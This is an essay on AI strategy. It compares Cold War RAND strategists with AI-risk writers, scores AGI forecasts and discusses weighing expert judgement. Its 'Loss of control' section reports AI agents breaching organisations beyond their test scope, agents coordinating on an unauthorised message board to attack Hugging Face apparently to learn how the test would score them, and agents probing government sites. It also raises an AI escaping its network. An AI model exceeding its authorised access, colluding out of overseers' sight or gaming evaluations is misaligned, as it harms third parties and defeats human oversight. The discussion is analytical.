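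White, the general who had heard Wohlstetter out in 1953, retired as chief of staff in 1961. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Just What the Air Force Needed* (1961) praised him as a "soldier-scholar". In 1963 he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that he was deeply apprehensive about the "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls" type of defence intellectual who had come to Washington. He doubted that overconfident young professors and mathematicians had the worldliness to stand up to the Soviet Union. White had also championed the B-70 bomber, which McNamara's office was stopping, so his anger had an institutional reason as well as an intellectual one.

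Scientists and political theorists raised harder objections. Patrick Blackett, a British physicist and Nobel laureate, had helped found operational research, the use of scientific methods to improve military operations, during the Second World War. In 1961 he criticised Wohlstetter and Kahn for applying the methods of wartime analysis to a war that had never happened. Analysts who advised the navy on convoy size in 1943 could check their predictions against the next month's sinkings, but analysts of nuclear war had no comparable data. Blackett also thought that a successful surprise attack on hundreds of bases was much harder than the theorists supposed.

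Philip Green, an American political scientist, argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that systems analysis and game theory made political and moral choices look scientific. A calculation of how many bombers would survive could be correct and still depend on an unexamined belief that Soviet leaders would attack whenever the odds looked good. Another critic, writing in The New York Review of Books, doubted that strategists whose institutes depended on government contracts had done much of a service, and said that they discussed strategy outside any political context.

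The Australian scholar Hedley Bull gave the best-known defence of the new strategists in *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (1968). He thought some of the criticism too scurrilous to answer but took the rest seriously. He granted that the strategists' work was abstract and speculative, because there had been no nuclear war to study, but argued that governments had to make decisions about nuclear weapons anyway, and that rejecting the analysts would leave those decisions to people who had thought about them less. He did not think strategists were more careless about morality than other people who wrote about war.

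In "What RAND Hath Wrought" (1971), Colin Gray, a young British strategist, complained that the civilians had applied theories from the nuclear stand-off to conflicts where those theories did not fit, and that they knew too little about the countries involved. His criticism was harder to dismiss than White's because he belonged to the same profession. Brodie largely agreed, writing in an article a few months later that many of his colleagues, especially the economists, knew little history and lacked political sense.

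### Where the civilians did badly

The clearest example is the missile gap, the supposed Soviet lead that alarmed Americans after Sputnik. In 1958, Air Force and CIA estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles within two or three years. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022) uses the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND then, to show how the estimates affected their readers. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks, and he and a colleague declined to join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. In 1961, American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about 40.

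RAND's analysts had built years of work on the estimates, though they had not produced them. Their arguments about vulnerable bombers still made sense, since any force an enemy could destroy on the ground invited attack in a crisis. Their account of Soviet intentions was much less sound. If Moscow had been planning a disarming strike, it would have built missiles as fast as it could during the only years when such a strike might have worked. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) argues that American analysts routinely attributed their own judgement to Soviet leaders and so misread the threat.

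Vietnam did more damage to their reputation. Kaplan describes a conversation in 1964 between Schelling and his friend John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official who was considering how to pressure North Vietnam by bombing it. They looked for a demand that the North would meet, that Americans could quickly confirm had been met, and that the North could not simply undo once the bombing stopped, but they could not think of one. Schelling said that a bombing campaign that had not worked after three weeks would never work. The main campaign began in March 1965 and lasted more than three years.

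Schelling's warning was good, and officials ignored it. In *Blind Oracles* (2006) the historian Bruce Kuklick argues that this was common, because officials mostly used the intellectuals' ideas to justify what they already wanted to do. If he is right, the civilians deserve less blame for Vietnam and also less credit for nuclear stability, since governments may have protected their missiles for their own reasons.

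In his 1997 article *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*, Betts sees a broader weakness in how the field developed. Brodie had asked for a rigorous study of strategy, but theories of nuclear deterrence flourished while empirical research on war lagged behind. A bright newcomer could contribute to deterrence theory within a year, but learning how Vietnamese villagers chose sides took longer, and training in logic or economics was little help.

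### The comparison with the AI-risk community

Several writers have looked to the nuclear age for lessons about AI. Allison's *National Insecurity of AI* (2024) recommends studying how scientists and strategists managed nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* argues that governments urgently need nuclear policy experts to work on AI. A LessWrong post, *Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories*, compares today's campaigners with the atomic scientists who called for international control in 1945 and 1946.

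Belfield's essay comes closest to comparing the AI-risk community with RAND. He finds in both the same sense of mission and secret insight, blunt arguments and talk of not bothering with a pension. He fears that good and clever people will become convinced of an "AGI gap" with China and push for an unnecessary sprint. One reader objected that the atomic scientists could not have known that Hitler had no serious bomb programme. Another pointed out that the essay concentrates on mistaken races and gives little space to rivals whom governments underestimated. Belfield replied that he meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to show which mistake was more common.

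Belfield uses RAND as a warning. Nobody seems to have examined at length whether the conditions that helped RAND's outsiders succeed also hold for the AI-risk community, so any answer is tentative.

RAND's analysts had access to secrets. RAND's fiftieth-anniversary volume (RAND 1996) describes a bargain in which the Air Force gave the researchers ready access at all levels and a great deal of freedom to choose their questions. The basing team could work from SAC's own list of existing and planned bases. RAND's *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952) mentions that the list was attached for colleagues.

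AI companies hold most of the secrets in their field. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. Some members of the AI-risk community, such as Aschenbrenner, have worked at those companies and know the technology better than the officials they advise, whereas RAND's civilians had to learn about bombers from the Air Force. But these former employees know little about secret programmes in China, and the missile gap suggests that clearances might not fix this. Secret files misled RAND's analysts about Soviet missiles, which they couldn't check, though the files were useful for studying American bases, which they could. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, which would give them something like RAND's access, but that access will be less useful if the evaluators can't choose their own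 questions.

RAND's best work also came from mixed teams. Wohlstetter and Rowen's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959) thanks more than 30 colleagues, including Brodie, Schelling, Kaufmann and several physicists and engineers. By contrast, an AI researcher and two technology executives wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Mixed teams such as Predd's and Rendall's have become more common since then.

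The Air Force paid for RAND's basing study, knew more than the analysts about flying bombers, and would have to live with the result. When officers gave a reason for rejecting a recommendation, the analysts had to answer it or change the recommendation. Most of the AI-risk community's proposals have had no such client. Philanthropic donors who already share the community's concerns pay for much of its work, and a government that dislikes a proposal can ignore it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission did take up the idea of an AGI project, but it is an advisory body and would not have had to run one.

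Depending on a client also has drawbacks, as the writer in The New York Review of Books complained. The Air Force wanted bombers and missiles, and its analysts spent the late 1950s worrying about a Soviet threat that justified buying them. AI-risk writers are freer to say that nobody should build the technology. An AI company that hired them to study its security would be closer to the Air Force's position and would be just as tempted to pay for conclusions it liked.

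The civilians at RAND also had years to develop their ideas. Between 1951 and 1959, RAND published more than 50 reports on the vulnerability of air bases and nuclear forces. MAIM has had about a year and a half of criticism, and some of its critics have already offered alternatives, which is fast compared with RAND. Whether there is time for the argument to mature depends on disputed forecasts. If Ding is right, there is plenty of time. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, governments will have to choose among proposals about as developed as the basing study was in its second or third year.

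The largest difference is that the bomb existed when Brodie and his colleagues wrote about it. Two cities had been destroyed, and the government measured the blast, heat and radiation in repeated tests. The strategists had to guess how leaders would behave, and most of RAND's worst mistakes were about that. Writers on superintelligence have to guess both how governments will behave and what the technology can do.

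The difference is smaller for the parts of the problem that already exist. Anyone with enough access could study American data centres as Wohlstetter's team studied bomber bases, by counting the sites, estimating how much computing power would survive different attacks, and comparing the cost of dispersal with the cost of guarding a few large campuses. The theft of model weights could be studied in a similar way. The Harrises came closest to this, but much of their evidence is harder to check than SAC's base list or the B-47's range.

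RAND's analysts wrote usefully about one weapon that nobody had yet built, the intercontinental missile. When Wohlstetter and Hoffman described it in 1954, they knew roughly how fast it would fly and how little warning it would give, because physics fixed both within narrow limits. This was enough to show that evacuating the bombers would stop working. Geist and Fearon are looking for comparable limits on superintelligence, but the ones they have found are much less useful for deciding what to build.

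## What the exchanges show about each side's expertise

RAND's civilians told the Air Force how many of its bombers a surprise attack would destroy, which it had not worked out for itself. The strategists who answered the AI-risk community sometimes told it things it had not worked out either, but the community itself was first to raise about half of the main objections. The dates in the table are those of the earliest published versions that are easy to find, so an obscure forum comment may predate some of them. Whether an objection needs training in strategy is a matter of judgement.

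| Objection | Earliest critic | Needs training in strategy? | Made within the AI-risk community? | Proposers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not improve as fast as Aschenbrenner expects | Hendrycks, 2024 | No | Yes, first | Answered in part in the original essay |
| A government project would provoke sabotage or war | Katzke and Futerman, 2025 | Some | Yes, first | Danger conceded, but Aschenbrenner wants a longer lead |
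| Nuclear weapons would still protect the country that came second | Geist, 2023 | Yes | Later and in part, by Delaney | Ignored |
| New technology changes armies and economies slowly | Ding and Dafoe, 2021 | Some | Yes, jointly | Answered in advance by Aschenbrenner |
| The United States and China are only months apart | Wildeford and Delaney, 2025 | No | Yes, first | Answered: automated research could stretch the lead |
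| Halting a project costs as much as having it sabotaged | Rehman and colleagues, 2025 | Some | Yes, by Abecassis weeks later | Conceded in part |
| Governments can't see a rival's progress well enough to use MAIM | Rehman and colleagues, 2025 | Some | In part, by Abecassis | Conceded as a problem of any race |
| MAIM would put both sides on a hair trigger | Rehman and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Little | Answered: the race is to blame |
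| An intelligence recursion may be too fast to interrupt | Abecassis, 2025 | No | Yes, first | Answered, with an earlier red line as a fallback |
| Bombing data centres to enforce a ban could start a nuclear war | Forum commenters, 2023 | No | Yes, first | Yudkowsky had already accepted the risk |
| Inspections expose too many secrets | Coe and Vaynman, 2020 | Yes | Yes, by Baker in 2023 | Answered in part by counting chips |

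Each group was the first to raise five of the eleven objections. The remaining one, Ding and Dafoe's, counts for both groups because they had worked on AI governance as well as the history of technology. Strategists were the first to raise the three that most clearly need their training, on nuclear retaliation, hair-trigger fears and inspection. All three concern how an armed state behaves when it feels threatened, a subject deterrence theorists have studied since the 1940s.

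The proposers conceded or answered ten of the objections at least in part, sometimes before anyone had raised them. The exception was the claim that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that lost the race. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that a state with sole possession of superintelligence "might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether". They named missile defence, new drones and cyberweapons as possible means, but did not discuss the decoys and disguised launchers that Geist had analysed two years earlier. They could hardly have answered Fearon, whose chapter came out the same month. Their case for sabotage depends on superintelligence threatening deterrence, since a country that can rely on its own missiles has much less reason to attack a rival's data centres.

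The two groups agreed most closely about MAIM. MIRI's Abecassis wrote a few weeks after RAND's analysts and may have read their commentary. But a shared policy does not explain the agreement, because MIRI wants a worldwide halt and the RAND analysts do not.

Strategists also disagree with one another. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller is much less hopeful than Kreps that AGI could forecast how a rival would react in a crisis. He expects decisions to go to war to be among the hardest things for it to predict, because so many factors influence them and there are few past cases to learn from. Their advice on secrecy also conflicts, since Kreps wants rivals to be able to see one another's computing power and test results, while Mueller lists concealment among the ways to protect AI facilities.

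### Forecasts that have come due

Aschenbrenner put dates on more of his predictions than anyone else in these exchanges, so he has given critics the most to check.

| Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Right on tests |
| Aschenbrenner: AI brings in more than $100 billion a year | 2025–26 | Roughly right for the industry |
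| Aschenbrenner: key AGI secrets leak to China | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Unknown |
| Aschenbrenner: open models lag by a couple of years | As AGI approaches | Wrong so far |
| Aschenbrenner: a government AGI project | 2027–28 | Open |
| Aschenbrenner: superintelligence | 2030 | Open |
| Brundage: AI is superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Brundage: computers do almost every computer-based task better and more cheaply than people | End of 2027 | Open |
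| Vaynman and Volpe: major powers reach AI milestones at about the same time | No date | Right so far |
| Vaynman and Volpe: AGI arrives | Early to mid-2030s | Open |
| Mueller: no AGI before the 2030s | 2030 | Open |
| Kreps: full AGI in 15 to 30 years | 2040–55 | Open |

Aschenbrenner did best on technology. When he wrote, Claude 3 Opus answered 60% of the questions on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and he expected models to master it within a generation or two. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, GPT-5 has since scored 88.4% without tools and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 94.3%. He also expected electricity to limit data centres more than chips would, and the wait for a large gas turbine has since reached six years.

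His revenue forecast is harder to score. In March 2026, *How did Leopold do?* compared his forecast of $100 billion with a best figure of $60 billion. By August, Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. The Business Times, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, put OpenAI's above $40 billion. The two run rates total more than $100 billion, but both extrapolate a full year from a shorter period.

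Aschenbrenner was clearly wrong about open models. In *Situational Awareness* he expected them to be a couple of years behind the best models. Since DeepSeek's R1, even the longer estimates put the lag at only about eight months. A scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), marks this as his one clear error.

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can check Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction about espionage. Axios quotes him as saying in June 2024 that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. A commenter on *How did Leopold do?* noted that no state-sponsored theft of model weights had come to light. Another replied that it was not obvious that evidence would have surfaced by now, which is reasonable because spies try to conceal their thefts.

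The two forum retrospectives warrant some caution because AI did much of the work. Claude did most of the grading in *How did Leopold do?*, and AI wrote more than 30% of the later scorecard's text, by its author's estimate.

Brundage, writing in 2025, expected AI to be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of that year. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the end of 2025, at a little over five hours, and a later correction may have cut that to about four. A model that fails half the tasks of that length is not superhuman at programming. AI came closer to superhuman performance in mathematics, but only after 2025. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics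 has fallen!*, Epoch AI declared its hardest set of mathematics problems saturated in September 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

Brundage's forecast for the end of 2027 is still open. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, though METR warns that its measurements above that length are unreliable. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles every four months or slightly longer. If it doubles every four months, it would reach about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, by the end of 2027, compared with about three working weeks at the seven-month pace of 2019 to 2025. Even the faster pace would not be enough to make Brundage right, because METR's measure allows a model to fail half the time and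 covers mostly software, while his forecast was about almost every task that people do on computers.

Epoch AI's index shows no sign yet of the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expects in 2028 or 2029. The best score rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch AI reports since 2024. Steady progress in 2026 is weak evidence against him, since he did not predict an explosion this early.

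In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The institute's definition is demanding, since AI would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, Mueller, Vaynman and Volpe were not unusually sceptical about AI. The dates they consider plausible are well before the experts' median, and Kreps's range includes it. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

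The strategists in the RAND and Penn volume made almost no forecasts that can be checked yet. An early AGI could still prove Mueller wrong, but unlike Brundage, he has not tried to predict a single year's progress. Vaynman and Volpe's assumption that no major power would be far behind another has held up well, and it contradicts Aschenbrenner's expectation that the leader would pull away.

### Loss of control and the incidents of 2026

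In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, only Brundage treats losing control of AI as a main danger. He worries that a system pursuing a harmless-sounding goal, such as advancing mathematics, might break out of its computer network so that nobody could interfere. Fearon also warns of "escape", but he means people gaining unregulated access to AGI and finding malicious uses for it. Kreps defines AGI as "not an artificial person but a general-purpose engine of prediction and planning". The failures she considers are flawed assumptions and hallucinations, and she does not discuss an AI acting against its users' wishes. Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would not check for such behavior either.

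Training in international relations does not explain why some analyses ignore loss of control. Rendall comes from that field, and Rendall and colleagues call any such analysis "drastically incomplete". They argue that a superintelligence that escaped human control might become an authority above states, which the world now lacks.

The gap barely weakens Fearon's case against racing, since the danger of losing control is another reason not to race. It matters more for Mueller, because his ways of averting an attack assume that someone decides to launch it.

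In 2026, AI agents attacked several organisations that nobody had meant them to attack. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests going back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test would score them. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites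 (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). No public account describes an agent breaking into a military system.

These incidents do not refute Mueller's judgement that an AI starting wars by itself is unlikely and avoidable in the near term. In the Anthropic and Hugging Face cases, the companies had given the agents hacking tasks, and the agents did not try to seize weapons or hold on to power.

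These incidents make it look less certain that such accidents are avoidable. Anthropic and OpenAI both know a great deal about AI hacking, yet both wrongly believed they had kept their tests away from other people's systems. An army using similar agents could make the same mistake with more dangerous equipment, although armed forces usually keep their most important weapons off the public internet.

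The incidents also expose a problem for deterrence, which works on people who decide whether to attack. Mueller mentions in a footnote that AI companies might attack their commercial rivals, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no orders from any company. A threat of retaliation against OpenAI would not have stopped them. It might have made OpenAI run its tests more carefully, but the company didn't know there was anything to prevent.

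OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese laboratory during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to American computers, and for a week the US government would have sincerely denied any involvement. Mueller assumes that wars do not start by accident, and the historical evidence for that is strong. China's leaders would still have to choose to retaliate, but they might do so because they mistook an accident for an American attack. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September could help only after the company had discovered what its agents had done.

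### What AI-risk writers missed

Aschenbrenner made an important mistake about China by expecting it to rely heavily on stolen algorithms. *How did Leopold do?* credits him with foreseeing China's progress in making chips and its advantage in electricity, but lists independent Chinese innovation among the things he missed. A commenter there added that Beijing had discouraged or delayed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, apparently to help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, which would be odd for a government sprinting to AGI.

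Aschenbrenner also gave little thought to how a rival would see his promises. In Situational Awareness he proposes that the American-led coalition promise not to use superintelligence offensively against countries that give up their own projects. Even Hendrycks and Khoja, who largely share his view of what superintelligence could do, expect rivals to distrust such assurances. A country that accepted the offer would have nothing to withhold if the United States later broke its word. To avoid this problem, Mueller prefers benefits that continue only while both sides behave.

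Aschenbrenner admits that he has not worked out how the government would run his project. He writes that the project's competence may be the most important unknown and that hardly anyone has studied it, and he asks scholars of American research agencies to do so. These gaps are hard to reconcile with his claim that the project is the only sane option.

Aschenbrenner also predicted how Washington would react to a shock. In early 2020 officials played down Covid, but within weeks Congress had approved trillions of dollars in spending. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, to help produce a similar turn towards a government AGI project. The attack on Hugging Face was a mild version of this. OpenAI paused some of its training and the government agreed to talks with Beijing, but Washington did not announce an AGI project. A worse incident could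 still help produce one before 2028.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, overlooked a different institutional problem. It recommends that governments avoid drastic steps to protect AI projects from sabotage. Mueller points out that private companies own most of the American AI industry and that much of it is redundant, so deliberately leaving it vulnerable would be physically and politically difficult. The government might have to stop companies from protecting their own property.

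Some people in the AI-risk community thought hard about escalation, including Katzke and Futerman and the forum commenters who objected to bombing data centres. But the proposals say little about how a conflict would end. Hendrycks and Khoja write that other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps" against a rival that would not negotiate. They don't specify those steps, which between nuclear powers might include war.

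Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, but calling MAIM "preemption" may not make it lawful. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal, while a preventive one usually is not. A state that bombed a data centre because it feared what a rival's AI might do a year later would have trouble justifying the attack legally, even if its fear was reasonable.

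## How to divide judgement between capability forecasters and strategists

An official who has to choose among these proposals must judge claims about software and about war, and few people know enough to judge both. The official can split each proposal into its premises and, for each premise, give most weight to the field that has evidence or a record of predictions that other people have checked.

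### Who knows about which premise

Most of the proposals depend on the same five premises.

| Premise | Who has the best evidence | What the evidence is | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the capability arrives | People who measure and forecast AI | Test scores, trends in computing power, dated forecasts | Whether progress speeds up once AI does the research |
| How far ahead the leader is | The same people, and intelligence agencies | Comparisons of released models, counts of chips | Secret models |
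| What the lead buys militarily | Strategists and military engineers | Wars, exercises, weapons tests | Weapons that only a superintelligence could design |
| What rivals will believe and do | Specialists on the rival country, diplomats, historians | Official documents, interviews, past crises | How leaders would react to something new |
| Whether the remedy makes things worse | Strategists on war and treaties, AI researchers on loss of control | Past arms races and inspections, incidents with AI agents | Any earlier race to superintelligence |

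AI forecasters' judgement deserves the most weight on the first premise, because anyone can check some of their predictions each year. Strategists' dates for AGI deserve less weight than their views on war. Likewise, Aschenbrenner's forecasts of test scores deserve more weight than his claim that a short lead in AI would let a country overpower a nuclear-armed state.

People who study a rival government closely can judge what it believes better than either capability forecasters or strategists. Deterrence theory describes how a frightened government might reason, but a person who reads Chinese official documents and talks to Chinese analysts can better judge whether Beijing is frightened.

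### An example with numbers

Suppose the official wants to know the chance that some country will use AGI to dominate a nuclear-armed rival within ten years. The figures here are invented.

| | AGI arrives | Large lead, if AGI arrives | Dominance, if there is a large lead | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 50% | 30% | 10% | 1.5% |
| AGI is more likely | 90% | 30% | 10% | 2.7% |
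| Dominance is more likely | 50% | 30% | 50% | 7.5% |

In this example, the argument about when AGI will arrive matters less than the argument about what a lead would achieve, though the first takes up much of the public debate. Being certain that AGI was coming would only double the starting estimate, while being certain that a large lead brings dominance would multiply it by ten. The result depends on where the official starts, though. An official who put the three chances at 95%, 80% and 90% would get 68%, and could not raise it much by changing any one of them. If Fearon persuaded that official to cut the last figure to 10%, the answer would fall to under 8%.

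The official also has to consider the risks of the remedy. Suppose that threatening to sabotage rival projects would halve the chance of dominance but add 2 percentage points to the chance of an equally bad war. If the chance of dominance is 1.5%, the threat removes 0.75 points of danger and adds 2, so it makes things worse. It still makes things worse at 2.7%, but at 7.5% it removes 3.75 points and is worth the risk. If the threat added only 1 point of danger, it would be justified at 2.7% but not at 1.5%, so the date of AGI can change the decision when the other figures leave it close.

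Getting such numbers from strategists is hard because they mostly express likelihood in words. Fearon says it is "not likely" that AGI will undo the core effects of nuclear weapons. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In the example above, a reader who took "not likely" to mean 5% would get 0.75%, while one who took it to mean 35% would get about 5%.

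### When one premise changes another

Multiplying chances in this way can produce large errors. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and so put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won, partly because a candidate popular enough to clear the first few hurdles was also likely to clear the rest. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

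The premises about AI are linked in the same way, because the kind of AI that arrives affects both the size of the lead and its military value. Suppose AGI could be one of two kinds, each equally likely. The first improves fast by doing its own research, produces a large lead in 55% of cases, and would give its owner a 19% chance of dominating a nuclear-armed rival. The second improves slowly, produces a large lead in 5% of cases, and would give its owner a 1% chance of dominating such a rival.

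A forecaster who averages the two kinds of AI will report a 30% chance of a large lead, and a strategist who averages them will report a 10% chance that such a lead brings dominance. The official multiplies these by the 50% chance of AGI and again gets 1.5%. But nearly all the large leads come from the first kind of AI, so the chance of dominance given a large lead is 17.5%, and the correct result is about 2.6%.

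New evidence can also shift all the figures at once. If AI companies showed that their systems could run a whole research programme without help, the official should expect AGI sooner, a larger lead and more surprising weapons. Raising the three figures to 70%, 50% and 20% gives an estimate of 7%, almost five times the original. The forecasters should therefore first describe the kinds of AI that might arrive, and the strategists should then give a separate answer for each kind.

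### How a novice can choose between experts

Experts will disagree about some of the premises even after they are separated. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between an outsider assessing the issue directly and assessing how reliable the experts are. Direct assessment is unpromising because training gives the experts a large advantage. The premise method uses both, since the official can check the arithmetic but has to take most of the inputs from someone else.

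The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to assess experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as degrees, signs of bias, and track record.

A novice who can't follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, though Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may show only that someone is a practised debater. In this debate, each side has left something important unanswered. MAIM's advocates have not dealt with Geist's work on decoys, and most of the strategists in the RAND and Penn volume say little about losing control of AI.

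Counting the experts who hold a view can overstate the evidence for it. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to predict AGI by 2030 if the prediction is true as if it is false. An official who started at 50% should move to 67% after hearing the prediction. A second expert who reached the same view independently should move the official to 80%. If the second expert would have agreed with the first whether the first was right or wrong, the official should stay at 67%. Goldman proves this result and adds that people in the same field often share an influence. Many AI forecasters use METR's measurements, and many strategists learned deterrence from Schelling. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. For example, a follower who had compared many experts before choosing one would add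 some evidence.

Degrees show that someone has mastered a field's methods, but the methods themselves may be poor. Goldman illustrates bias with a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI company has an obvious interest in predicting transformative AI, but the interest of a whole profession is harder to see. Scholars who have spent their careers on nuclear deterrence would lose some of their standing if AI made it obsolete, and surveying more of them would not correct for that.

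Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may become easy for anyone to check. Few people can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. A forecast of next year's test scores will soon be just as easy to check, whereas a claim that a disarming nuclear strike would fail will be easy to check only if somebody tries one.

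### What Tetlock measured

The best-known study of political experts' track records grew out of an argument about nuclear war. In 1984 the psychologist Philip Tetlock joined a National Research Council committee on how to prevent it. Liberal experts thought Ronald Reagan's policies were making the Soviet leadership more hard-line, and conservatives doubted that the Soviet system could reform itself. Neither group expected a reformer like Mikhail Gorbachev, yet both explained his reforms in ways that fitted their existing beliefs.

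Tetlock then spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. He asked them, for example, whether a country's military spending would rise, fall or stay about the same over a given number of years. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported on more than 80,000 of their probability estimates. The average expert did little or no better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Events the experts had called impossible happened about 15% of the time. Specialists on a region barely beat well-informed people who specialised in something else.

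The experts who forecast worst tended to explain everything with one big idea, and they were especially poor at long-range forecasts in their own specialities. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily did better. This is a reason to be cautious about both a strategist who sees every new weapon as another case of mutual deterrence and an AI researcher who thinks an intelligence explosion will decide everything.

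Tetlock's results count most heavily against the fourth premise, which concerns how governments will behave, and much less against the strategists' other claims. He mostly scored predictions of what would happen, whereas strategic advice is usually about what would happen if a government took a particular step. Nobody can score most such advice, because nobody can observe both what happens if the government takes the step and what happens if it doesn't. He also did not test whether his experts understood weapons, and an analyst who can't predict the next war may still know that radar can't penetrate a mountain. Fearon makes a similar distinction, since he doubts that any machine could forecast a war but bases his own argument on how hard nuclear forces are to find and destroy.

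The study also includes no comparison with AI forecasters, whose longer-range forecasts might have done just as badly. In a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011, Tetlock and his colleagues found some amateurs who were consistently accurate, but most of the questions closed within about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, now asks similar forecasters about AGI, and nobody will be able to score many of their answers for decades.

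### Deterrence theory without a nuclear war

Two nuclear-armed powers have faced each other since 1949 without fighting a nuclear war, but this is weak evidence about how safe they have been. If the risk of such a war had been 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years to 2026 would have been about 93%. At 1 in 100 it would still have been 46%, and at 3 in 100 about 10%. The record makes the highest of these risks unlikely but is too short to distinguish between the other two. It also doesn't show that deterrence prevented a war, since the great powers had other reasons to avoid a third world war.

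Scholars have looked for more evidence in crises and threats that stopped short of nuclear war, including in two studies published in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization*. Matthew Kroenig found that in crises between nuclear powers, the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to get its way. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats and found that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at forcing an opponent to give in. Fearon's account of North Korea, which kept its bombs despite America's huge advantage in warheads, fits the second study better. Kroenig had only 20 crises, so a few different judgements about who had won could have changed his result.

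How much deference deterrence theorists deserve therefore depends on the claim. They deserve a good deal when they describe how nuclear forces survive an attack, because navies practise hiding and finding submarines, and engineers test missiles. Fearon's conclusion depends mostly on facts like these, plus the modest assumption that leaders will not risk their cities on an untested plan. Theorists deserve less deference when they predict how governments would behave under an entirely new arrangement. When Mazarr says MAIM would put both sides on a hair trigger, he reasons from Cold War cases. He may be right, but he can't point to a record of similar predictions that came true.

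No nuclear war has tested the strategists' theories, but nobody has observed a superintelligence either, so the lack of a test is not a reason to prefer the AI-risk community's view of what a lead in AI would achieve.

### Trespassing and kinds of expertise

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel prizes and later claimed that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. The philosopher Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses him as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks the evidence, or the skill to interpret it. The harder cases involve what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, explaining what killed the dinosaurs takes geology, climatology and the study of fossils. Whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power is also a hybridized question, so AI researchers and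 strategists are both trespassing when they answer it confidently.

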